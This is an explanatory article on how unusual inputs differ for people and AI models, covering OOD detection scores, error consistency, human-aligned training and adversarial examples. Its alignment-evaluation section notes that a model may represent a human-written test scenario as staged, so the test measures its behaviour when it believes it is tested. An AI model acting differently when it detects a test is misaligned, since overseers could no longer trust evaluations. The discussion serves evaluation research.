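# How people and AI models differ over what counts as unusual

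## What does it mean for an input to be unusual to a person or to a model?

An input is unusual to a person or a model when it differs from what that person or model normally receives. The inputs that are unusual to people often differ from those that are unusual to trained AI models, because people and models learned from different material and respond to different properties of it. This difference matters to engineers whose systems must hand unfamiliar cases to a human, and to researchers who test whether AI models behave as intended. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures.

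Two images show that people and networks can disagree in both directions. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a lion labels a copy "library" after a change too slight for anyone to see. The other image is a square of static, meaningless to people, which a network labels a lion with near certainty. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes both, the library case from earlier work by another group and the static from its own experiments. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports changing a network's label by shifting pixel values by only about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

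### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over many examples until the outputs mostly match the right answers. The training distribution is the range of inputs those examples are drawn from and how often each kind occurs. Activations are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The model's confidence usually means the probability of the most probable label.

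A model's confidence does not necessarily drop when its input is strange. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

The usual technical term for a strange input is "out-of-distribution", or OOD. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) give a typical definition in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, in which the training images come from one distribution P, the "in-distribution", and the OOD images come from a different distribution Q. This definition is very broad, since two distributions can differ in any respect. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, object that researchers use the term ambiguously, so people may think they have made progress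 on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. The term is safe to use only if the writer says in what respect the distributions differ and how that difference is measured.

### Four senses of "unusual to a model"

An input is rare in training if the training data contained little or nothing like it. Anyone with the data could check this without running the model. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that, oddly, tests built on this sense of "unusual" depend on the task and the training set, not on the network being tested. Two networks trained on the same photographs therefore have the same out-of-distribution inputs, even if they fail on different ones.

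The other senses depend on the network. Output uncertainty means the model spreads its answer over several options or gives it with low confidence. Activation distance means the input produces activations far from those produced by training inputs. Represented strangeness means the model internally encodes that the input is odd, fake, unknown or staged.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an input's rarity in the training data and the model's uncertainty about it do not rise and fall together. In one of their examples, a network trained only on cats and dogs has no third label to give. If it is shown an aeroplane that happens to share with dogs whichever feature separates them from cats, it may answer "dog" with high confidence.

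The reverse happens in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of its pictures contain objects from several of its label categories. Networks trained on ImageNet give more uncertain answers on these pictures than on the rest, although these pictures come from the same distribution as the training data.

An input that is rare in a model's training data can also produce activations close to those of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network didn't need to distinguish dogs from cats to tell those three classes apart, so the dogs' activations largely overlapped with the cats'. A distance score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar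 one, so guessing would give 0.5.

A hypothetical case can illustrate represented strangeness. A language model, which predicts the next word of a text, processes a satirical news story. Satire is common online, so the story need not be rare in the training data. Its wording may be easy to predict, and the activations it produces may be similar to those from many other texts. The model could still encode that the events are made up, and the other three measurements would not detect this. Whether real models carry such a signal is an empirical question that output probabilities cannot settle.

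### Unfamiliar, hard to recognise, implausible

People also have more than one sense of "unusual". An okapi in good light is clearly visible but unfamiliar to most visitors at a zoo. A dog in thick fog is familiar but hard to recognise. A sofa in the middle lane of a motorway is familiar and easy to recognise, but its location is implausible.

With people, nobody can go back and inspect the training data. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, make this their starting point: humans learn from a lifetime of varied experience and have no finite, controlled training distribution to deviate from. Their substitute is performance. They take a set of distorted images, measure how often people name the object correctly, and compare that with accuracy on clean images:

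Δ = (mean score on distorted images − mean score on clean images) / (standard deviation on clean images)

The score here is the log-odds of a correct answer, log(a / (1 − a)) for accuracy a. A large negative Δ means the distortion pushed people far outside their normal range. People's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the clean baseline in only 7 of the 65 distortion conditions, but it was still better than chance in 54 of the 65 conditions. Most distortions therefore make recognition harder but not impossible, so people and models can be compared across a wide range of difficulty.

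Δ measures only difficulty, so a sharp photograph of the sofa on the motorway would score as ordinary. *OODBench* (2026) addresses what Δ leaves out. It defines OOD in terms of human perception, as objects unrelated to a picture's main subject or abnormal forms of a familiar object. It distinguishes these from "hard samples", which belong to the training distribution but lie in its sparse tail.

### Where people and models part ways

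Crossing the two points of view gives four cases.

| | Ordinary to the model | Unusual to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary to people** | A daylight photograph of a lion, labelled "lion" | The same photograph with invisible noise, labelled "library" |
| **Unusual to people** | Static that the network labels "lion" with near certainty | Static to which the network gives no label with much confidence |

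The subject here is the pair of cells where the two disagree: the altered lion and the confidently labelled static.

The table is misleading, however, unless its columns specify a sense of "unusual." The altered lion is unusual by rarity in training, since ordinary photographs do not contain noise computed to mislead a network, and it is often unusual by activation distance too. It need not be unusual by output uncertainty. One digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The confidently labelled static is ordinary only by output uncertainty, and it would move to the other column if the table used rarity in training instead.

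Static in general does not get a confident label either. Nguyen and colleagues had to search for their examples with an algorithm that mutated images and kept whichever raised the network's confidence. For the network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 20,000 rounds produced static with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes, and the median confidence was 21.59%. Both cells in the table's bottom row come from this experiment.

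### The standard scores

Researchers have several formulas for measuring how unusual an input is. Below, f₁, f₂, … are a classifier's logits for an input x.

The maximum softmax probability is the model's confidence, used as a detector:

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

A low softmax confidence, which indicates output uncertainty, flags the input as unusual. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. For example, logits of (5, 1, 1) and (12, 8, 8) both give a confidence of about 0.96.

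The energy score keeps the level:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

For those two sets of logits, the energies are about −5.04 and −12.04, and the higher number counts as more unusual. (The general formula includes a temperature, set to 1 here.) Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed this score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* because, they argued, training lowers the energy of training inputs. In their example, a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart for a threshold to separate the two inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed a more serious problem with confidence than rounding, which is that a very common type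 of network almost always gives confident answers to inputs far enough from its training data.

Language models have their own pair. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text of N words:

surprisal(wₜ) = −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

perplexity = exp( (1/N) Σₜ surprisal(wₜ) )

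If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average surprisal is log 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words.

Surprisal does not fit neatly under any of the four senses, but it is probably best read as the model's own estimate of how rare the text is. It differs from output uncertainty because a model can put nearly all its probability on one word when a different word comes next. Surprisal is then high even though uncertainty was low.

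An input that is improbable under the training data can still be more likely to have come from there than from elsewhere. In a one-dimensional illustration by Li and colleagues, the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the foreign data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of −3 is rare in the training data but about 3,000 times rarer in the foreign data, so it is strong evidence that the reading came from the training data. Judging whether an input is foreign therefore also requires information about how the foreign data are distributed, which a model of the training data alone does not provide.

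Mahalanobis distance is the standard measure of activation distance. Let x now stand for the input's activations, μ for the average activations over training inputs, and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ divides each displacement by the usual amount of variation in its direction. Suppose two directions vary independently, with variances 1 and 0.01 (standard deviations 1 and 0.1). An input 3 units from the average in the first direction has d² = 9/1 = 9, so d = 3. An input only 0.5 units from the average in the second direction has d² = 0.25/0.01 = 25, so d = 5. The first input is six times as far from the average in ordinary distance, but the second is more unusual because training inputs vary so little in its direction.

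In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute an average for each of a classifier's labels and use a single covariance matrix, Σ, for all labels. They measure how unusual an input is by its distance to the nearest average.

Low-variance directions matter in real networks too. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, sorted the 512 directions of one image network's final activations by variance. The top nine held about 70% of the variance and were enough to label images with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for the other 503. Yet detecting foreign images depended almost entirely on those 503. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that images altered to mislead the network spread out more than ordinary images along low-variance directions, which is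 why the altered lion counts as unusual by activation distance. An input can therefore be far from ordinary inputs in directions that barely affect the label, without necessarily changing the network's confidence.

### New objects and changed conditions

An input can depart from the training distribution by showing a new kind of thing (semantic shift) or a familiar kind of thing under new conditions (covariate shift). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with examples from driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle category, while a street at night with familiar objects is a covariate shift for a system trained on daytime scenes.

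If X is the input and Y is its label, covariate shift changes P(X) but leaves the set of labels the same. Semantic shift changes P(Y) and also P(X), since new kinds of things look different. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) classify adversarial examples as covariate shift. These are inputs deliberately altered to make a model respond differently from a person, and an altered picture of a lion still has the correct label "lion". Static has no correct label, so it is closer to semantic shift.

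What a model should do with an unusual input depends on whether the shift is semantic or covariate. A classifier can't correctly label an input from a new category, so it should decline to answer. It should usually still classify correctly when the only change is fog or a different camera, which is why most researchers who work on OOD detection use "OOD" to mean semantic shift. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions in high-risk work such as medical imaging, where it may be better to refuse any input that deviates from the training data. The distinction is less clear for language models because they have no fixed list of labels. A request for a kind of task absent from training resembles a semantic shift, and a routine request in a strange file format resembles a covariate shift.

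*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a detector should reject exactly those inputs on which the model's prediction differs from what people expect, whichever shift is responsible and even if there is none. This makes the disagreement explicit, but it treats "unusual" as meaning "wrong", even though a model can be right about a very strange picture or wrong about an ordinary one.

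### Why alignment evaluators care

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, especially in situations where it might not. Training cannot cover every situation, so evaluators look for ones it left out. But people write the tests, and they tend to choose situations that seem unusual to people, such as an emergency, a bribe, or an order no reasonable manager would give. Such tests sample only the part of the table's bottom row that makes sense to a human reader.

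Test authors seldom write tests for inputs that look routine to them but are far from anything in the model's training data, because nothing about these inputs catches their attention. They also leave out gibberish that a model would act on with full confidence, because they would dismiss it as meaningless. Borrowing inputs from real use helps somewhat, since users do things that no test author would think of, but a person still has to decide which of the millions of transcripts to examine closely.

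A model may encode a scenario as staged even when the scenario's author considers it perfectly natural. A test that uses the scenario then measures how the model behaves when it represents its situation as a test.

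## How far do human and model judgments of images differ?

Researchers compare people with models by showing both the same pictures, but accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether they judge those pictures alike. Two observers who each label 90% of a set correctly may mislabel the same tenth of the pictures or two entirely different tenths. In the second case, the pictures that one observer finds hard are easy for the other.

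### Counting shared mistakes

The usual measure of this is error consistency. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree. It takes into account only whether each response was right or wrong. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the share of trials on which both are right or both are wrong should be

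expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the observers get exactly the same pictures wrong, and a κ of 0 means they share no more mistakes than expected by chance.

Suppose two observers each judge 90% of pictures correctly and are both right or both wrong on 86%. If their mistakes were unrelated, their expected agreement would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so κ = 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. Out of 100 pictures, each observer gets 10 wrong, and they share three of those mistakes. Unrelated observers would share one on average. κ is low despite the 86% agreement because most of that agreement comes from both observers usually being right.

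Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among 16 categories. They gave the same pictures to 16 networks trained on ImageNet. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, κ between two people averaged 0.33, while κ between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, was 0.068. For CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, κ with people was 0.066. κ between the two networks was 0.71. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, had a κ of 0.080 with people, so years of rising accuracy had not made the networks' mistakes on these pictures more human. On silhouettes, however, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did make more human-like mistakes.

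A κ near zero is good evidence that two observers work differently, but a high κ is weaker evidence that they work the same way, because different methods can fail on the same inputs.

Kappa also depends on accuracy more than it appears to. If a person is 75% accurate, a model is 95% accurate, and the person also fails on every picture the model gets wrong, their mistakes overlap as much as possible. Yet they agree on only 80% of trials, against 72.5% expected by chance, which gives a κ of 0.27. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that κ can therefore rate a model as less human-like merely because it is more accurate than people. They show that when accuracies are equal, κ is the probability that one observer copies the other's response, if the two respond independently on all other trials. An observer who copied 22% of the time would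 get the κ of 0.22 above.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise attributes at least part of the low consistency between people and models to differences in accuracy. In its own comparison with monkeys, κ was 0.13 between networks and monkey brains and 0.22 between the two monkeys, a much smaller gap.

Klein and colleagues also checked how much of the published difference could be noise. They took a 2021 benchmark that compares people with 52 networks on distorted pictures, resampled its trials many times and recalculated every κ. People remained more consistent with one another than with any model, but each model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The gap between people and models is therefore probably real, while most of the small differences between neighbouring models are probably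 noise. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, but the benchmark has 160 to 640 pictures per condition.

### A scale based on human difficulty

Xu and colleagues used data from the same benchmark in their March 2026 study, but sorted the distortions by how hard they were for people. Their score, Δ, measures how many standard deviations the log-odds of a correct answer are from the average for clean pictures. That average was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone scored 70% under a distortion, the log-odds would be 0.85 and Δ would be about −4.6. Δ would be −7.6 at 50% correct, and about −17 if people were guessing among the 16 categories.

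They then checked whether the scores fall into groups by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of numbers as several overlapping bell curves. Four was the best number of curves by two standard criteria. The extreme group contained exactly the conditions in which people did no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues then compared 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks (CNNs) pass small filters across a picture. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut it into patches and relate the patches to one another. Vision-language models (VLMs) learn from pictures paired with text. The researchers averaged κ with a stricter measure of whether two observers gave the same wrong label to pictures they both got wrong. They then divided the result by the value for pairs of people.

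| Regime | Human performance | Families with the most human-like mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to that on clean pictures | Not ranked, since mistakes are rare |
| Near-OOD | Moderately lower | VLMs and CNNs, ahead of ViTs |
| Far-OOD | Much lower, at a rate that varies by distortion | VLMs and ViTs, ahead of CNNs |
| Extreme-OOD | At chance | Not ranked, since nobody recognises the object |

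In the far-OOD regime, agreement between CNNs and people (κ) approached zero for blurred pictures and pictures covered in random noise. No model in either regime agreed with people nearly as much as two people agreed with each other.

Defining the shift by training data would not have allowed this comparison. A pencil sketch falls outside the training data for a network trained only on photographs, but probably not for one trained on pictures from the web, so the degree of shift would differ between models and be undefined for people. Distortion settings don't provide a common scale either. In the benchmark, setting 1 of a filter that leaves only fine edges lowers human performance about as much as setting 5 of a filter that leaves only a blur. Pooling all the settings would also have hidden that CNNs and ViTs swap ranks.

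Some evidence supports sorting conditions by difficulty. The category-by-category pattern of people's mistakes depended more on how hard the condition was (a standardised effect of about 0.60) than on the type of distortion (about 0.16).

The family rankings are harder to interpret. ViTs were often more accurate than the other families under mild distortion, so their low score there could partly result from the penalty that Klein and colleagues describe. The training data also differed, with nearly all the CNNs and ViTs trained on ImageNet and the VLMs on captioned pictures. Xu and colleagues say it is unclear whether architecture or training explains the differences between families.

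Because Δ measures only difficulty for people, the lion with invisible noise would land in the reference regime, together with untouched photographs.

### Ordinary photographs

Models can also lose accuracy on natural photographs that people find no harder than usual. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) found that five trained people were equally accurate on both sets, so ImageNetV2 is not out-of-distribution by the human-centred definition.

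But part of the models' loss may be an artefact of how the two sets were matched. Recht and colleagues matched them using the share of crowd workers who accepted a label for a picture. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in those shares let harder pictures into the new set, and that correcting for it leaves only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. It is unclear how this fits with the human result, but perhaps people who had studied all 1,000 categories could correctly label pictures that made crowd workers hesitate. The models in these comparisons date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the gap may be quite different now.

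### When people would decline to answer

All the tests above assume that each picture has a correct label, so they miss much of how people treat strange inputs. If people are asked which of ten animals is in a picture of a truck, they will say "none of them". *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of 900 pictures to test whether models do the same. Its ten labels are familiar mammals such as the tiger, the zebra and the human.

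The pictures come in eight categories. A model should answer for three: an ordinary photograph of a zebra, a zebra somewhere unexpected (such as crossing a road), and an ordinary photograph with adversarial noise. It should decline to answer for four: an unrelated object, a creature with an elephant's head and a zebra's body, a close relative (such as a donkey), and a zebra in some form other than a photograph (such as a print on clothing). The eighth category contains photographs that the researchers cropped or corrupted by varying amounts.

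For this last category, the researchers based the targets on human responses. They had 134 crowd workers judge each picture, and each worker chose one of the ten mammals or an option meaning "none, uncertain or unrecognisable". If 60% chose "tiger" and 40% declined, a model matches people perfectly when it gives "tiger" a probability of 0.6 and declining a probability of 0.4. In the other seven categories the researchers fixed the targets in advance, and some of these reflect the rules of the task more than human perception. For example, anyone can recognise the zebra printed on a shirt, and the only reason the model should decline is that the task restricts its answers to photographs.

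Lee, Kim and colleagues trained five kinds of network on ordinary photographs, about 1,250 per animal, and combined each with eight methods for deciding when to decline. They measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the human target on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With a network called DenseNet, one method based on softmax confidence came within 0.08 of the target on ordinary photographs, but it almost never declined when it should have, and its distance was 0.997 in all four of those categories. A method that measures how far an image is from the nearest training pictures, in the network's activations, scored 0.27 on ordinary photographs and between 0.61 and 0.66 where it should have declined. Its average of 0.52 was the best of any combination, but still a poor match. No combination got below 0.54 on the cropped and corrupted pictures.

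The reliability scores published with the dataset imply that the most reliable combination gave 257 wrong answers on the 900 pictures and the least reliable gave 635.

Unexpected backgrounds caused more trouble than adversarial noise in all 40 combinations. This comparison might be misleading, because an image generator made the pictures with unexpected backgrounds and the networks could have been reacting to traces the generator left. The researchers also computed the noise against other networks, which probably weakened it. The training sets were also small, so the results are better evidence about the methods for declining to answer than about how large models process images.

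### Pictures made to divide two models

Two good models agree with each other and with people on most ordinary pictures, so those pictures cannot be used to tell which model is more like a person. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) therefore synthesised pictures to make two models disagree.

Take two classifiers of handwritten digits, A and B. The procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a score, here for a picture that A should read as a 7 and B as a 3:

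c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the image containing a 7. Since c is the smallest of the four terms, it is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. For example, terms of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9 give a c of 0.8, which is above Golan and colleagues' threshold of 0.75.

People then judge the picture. They cannot agree with both models, so their answer is evidence against at least one of them, and against both if they see no digit. Making an adversarial example, by contrast, requires an assumption about the right answer, usually that a small enough change leaves the true label unchanged.

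Thirty people rated 100 ordinary digits and 720 pictures designed to make two models disagree, giving the probability that each digit was present. Golan and colleagues correlated these ratings with the outputs of nine models. Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they learn only to map pictures to labels. When both models used to design a picture were ordinary discriminative networks, the picture was usually meaningless to people, which counted against both networks. Extra training on pictures without digits did not solve this. The best predictor of human ratings was a generative model, which learns what pictures of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the input. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small colour photographs, a hybrid of the two approaches predicted the ratings best.

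No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of everyone else's ratings did. Golan and colleagues used that average to estimate the highest attainable correlation, because people disagree with one another and even a perfect model could not reach 1. The best generative model's lead also did not extend to ordinary digits, where discriminative networks predicted people better.

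Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may be partly generative. That would explain the ranking, because training a network only to separate labels does little to constrain its answers on images far from its training pictures. The models may also have fallen short because the study compared a single trained copy of each with many people, and any quirks of that copy would lower its score.

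### Training models on human judgments

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training can reduce the difference between human and model judgments, starting with how models organise objects. People treat a dog and a fish as related because both are animals. But in one standard network, the activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

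Muttenthaler and colleagues' method, AligNet, uses a task in which a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. They started with an existing collection of 4.7 million of these choices from 12,340 people. They adjusted the activations of a large image model, the "teacher", until its similarities reproduced the choices and people's uncertainty about them. Then they ran the teacher on ten million new triplets of ImageNet pictures and trained other models to reproduce its probabilities, which provided far more training examples than people could have labelled.

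On new triplets drawn from very different categories, the original models picked the same picture as most people between 36% and 57% of the time. After training, they did so 66% to 69% of the time. A single person agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time, so the trained models predicted the typical answer better than a typical person did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, did about as well as the better image models did before training, and much worse than they did afterward.

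The training also brought the models' uncertainty closer to that of people, who take longer over choices they are unsure of. Before the training, the models' uncertainty on these triplets had almost no relation to human response times, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. Afterwards the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured robustness. ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify and people handle better. Every model's accuracy on it rose, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Accuracy also rose for every model on tests where the training and test pictures come from different subgroups of the same category. When models had to learn a category from one labelled example, results improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

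The human judgments may not explain all of the improvement, because the models were also learning from a stronger "teacher" model. In the preprint of the same work, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report a control in which the teacher had not been adjusted towards human choices. One classifier's score on the original odd-one-out task rose from 34.9% to 47.5% with the unadjusted teacher, and to 60.5% with the adjusted one. About half of the improvement on that task therefore came from learning from a stronger model, and something similar could be true of the robustness gains.

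### Whether models should match people

Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgment contains flaws and contradictions, and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable. VisAlign's reliability score, for example, gives no points to a model that correctly names an animal in a picture too corrupted for most people to recognise, but gives one point to a model that declines to answer. A score like this discourages building models that see better than people do, which would be a poor goal for a medical scanner.

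Xu and colleagues argue for similarity on the grounds of trust, because people can more easily anticipate and accept a failure they might have made themselves. That seems right for a system working alone, but the argument is weaker when a person checks the model's work, because a reviewer who makes the same mistakes will not catch them. In the earlier example of two observers with 90% accuracy, both would get one picture in 100 wrong if their mistakes were unrelated, and ten if κ were 1. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that combining several networks helps most when their mistakes are independent.

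A model would be more useful if it matched people's uncertainty rather than their mistakes. A model that is unsure about the pictures people find ambiguous can pass those pictures on without copying people's wrong answers. AligNet's results on response times are evidence that training can bring a model's uncertainty closer to people's. Error consistency cannot measure this change because it uses only whether each answer was right.

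## Why can an input that looks ordinary to people mislead a model?

The lion that a network labels "library" after an invisible change is an adversarial example with a small perturbation. To make one, a researcher starts from a picture x with the correct label c and searches for a change δ that meets two conditions:

most probable label for x + δ ≠ c, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second condition limits the size of the change. In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε, often set to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. Another version, the L2 norm, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change. Both limits are rough measures of whether people would notice the change. Rotating a picture by a few degrees exceeds either limit, although anyone would call it the same picture.

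### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score changes it by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score falls by 5. If the model gave the correct label a probability of 95%, its score was log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The new score of −2.06 corresponds to a probability of about 11%.

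Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They would typically move this score by about 0.05, which leaves the probability near 95%. A person sees the same faint speckle in both versions, although their effects on the model's score differ by a factor of a hundred.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Changes that left the digits easy for people to read raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argue that deep networks have the same weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

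The strict form of this explanation is probably wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) follows the exact output of networks along straight lines leading away from a picture, and finds more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Small changes to the input can still add up to a large effect, since an output can bend many times and still rise. But this doesn't explain what the network is responding to when the changes add up.

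### Outside the data or part of it

Some explanations hold that the altered picture lies geometrically outside the training distribution. Photographs occupy only a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several earlier papers in which adversarial examples lie off this surface. Training pictures never vary in directions that leave the surface, so training does little to constrain how the network responds to such changes. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) prove a version of this for two-layer networks in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. They show that the dimensions outside the surface do not reduce accuracy on ordinary data, but make the network more vulnerable to changes that leave the surface.

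Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared real photographs with the images that networks classify confidently. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, each photograph made of 3,072 numbers. By their main measure, real photographs of one class vary in about 10 independent directions, while the images that a standard network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence vary in about 3,060. Those images form a region that extends in nearly every direction and so passes close to every picture, which means a small change to a picture can move it into the region. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had lower-dimensional regions, though even the best had regions of about 250 dimensions.

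These measurements may partly result from the fragility they are supposed to explain. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each region by starting from random static and adjusting it until the network's confidence passed 90%. If a network is fragile, very small adjustments are enough, so the samples stay close to random static, which varies in almost every direction anyway.

The main rival account is that the change contains real evidence for the wrong label, in a form people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

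E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted change:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose two features both score 0.9 on the first formula. The worst change lowers one score by 0.2, to 0.7, so that feature is robust. It lowers the other by 1.5, to −0.6, so that feature now points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, robust or not, so it doesn't favor ears over a faint pixel pattern if both predict "cat" equally well.

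### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They began with a network that had gone through adversarial training, or training on the worst small alterations of each picture. For each training picture, they took another one at random, adjusted its pixels until the network's last-layer activations nearly matched those for the first picture, and gave it the first picture's label. In principle, the only useful features left in these adjusted pictures are those the adversarially trained network relies on. They then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way.

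A control experiment used the same procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The resulting pictures still looked mostly like the random starting pictures, so their labels looked wrong to people.

| Training | Unaltered test pictures | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
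| Ordinary, on robust-feature pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The limits use the L2 norm, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly over a picture would move each value by about two steps out of 255. The third row matters most for robustness because its network gained some resistance from a change in its training pictures alone. The last row shows that a network can learn to classify real photographs from pictures whose labels make no sense to people.

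In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly, by at most 0.5, until an ordinary network gave it a chosen target label, then relabelled the picture with that target. One version used random targets. The other always used the next class in the list, so every picture labelled "cat" looked to people like a bird. They trained new networks on each set and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

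On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with shifted ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On larger photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine classes, it was 87.9% and 64.4%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

The results with shifted labels are stronger evidence. Anyone who learned from what is visible in those pictures would call every real bird a cat and get almost everything wrong, so the network could only have learned to recognise real cats from the invisible changes.

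This account also explains why an example made to mislead one network often misleads another, since networks trained on similar data should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five kinds of network and found that those that learned the most from the shifted-label pictures were also misled most often by examples made for the original network.

### Objections and replies

In the random-label version, the alterations could also have introduced faint traces of features that people do see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple model on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-label pictures, so some of the original result probably comes from such traces. From the shifted-label pictures it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. The original shifted-label result of 43.7%, though lower, is therefore the more reliable evidence.

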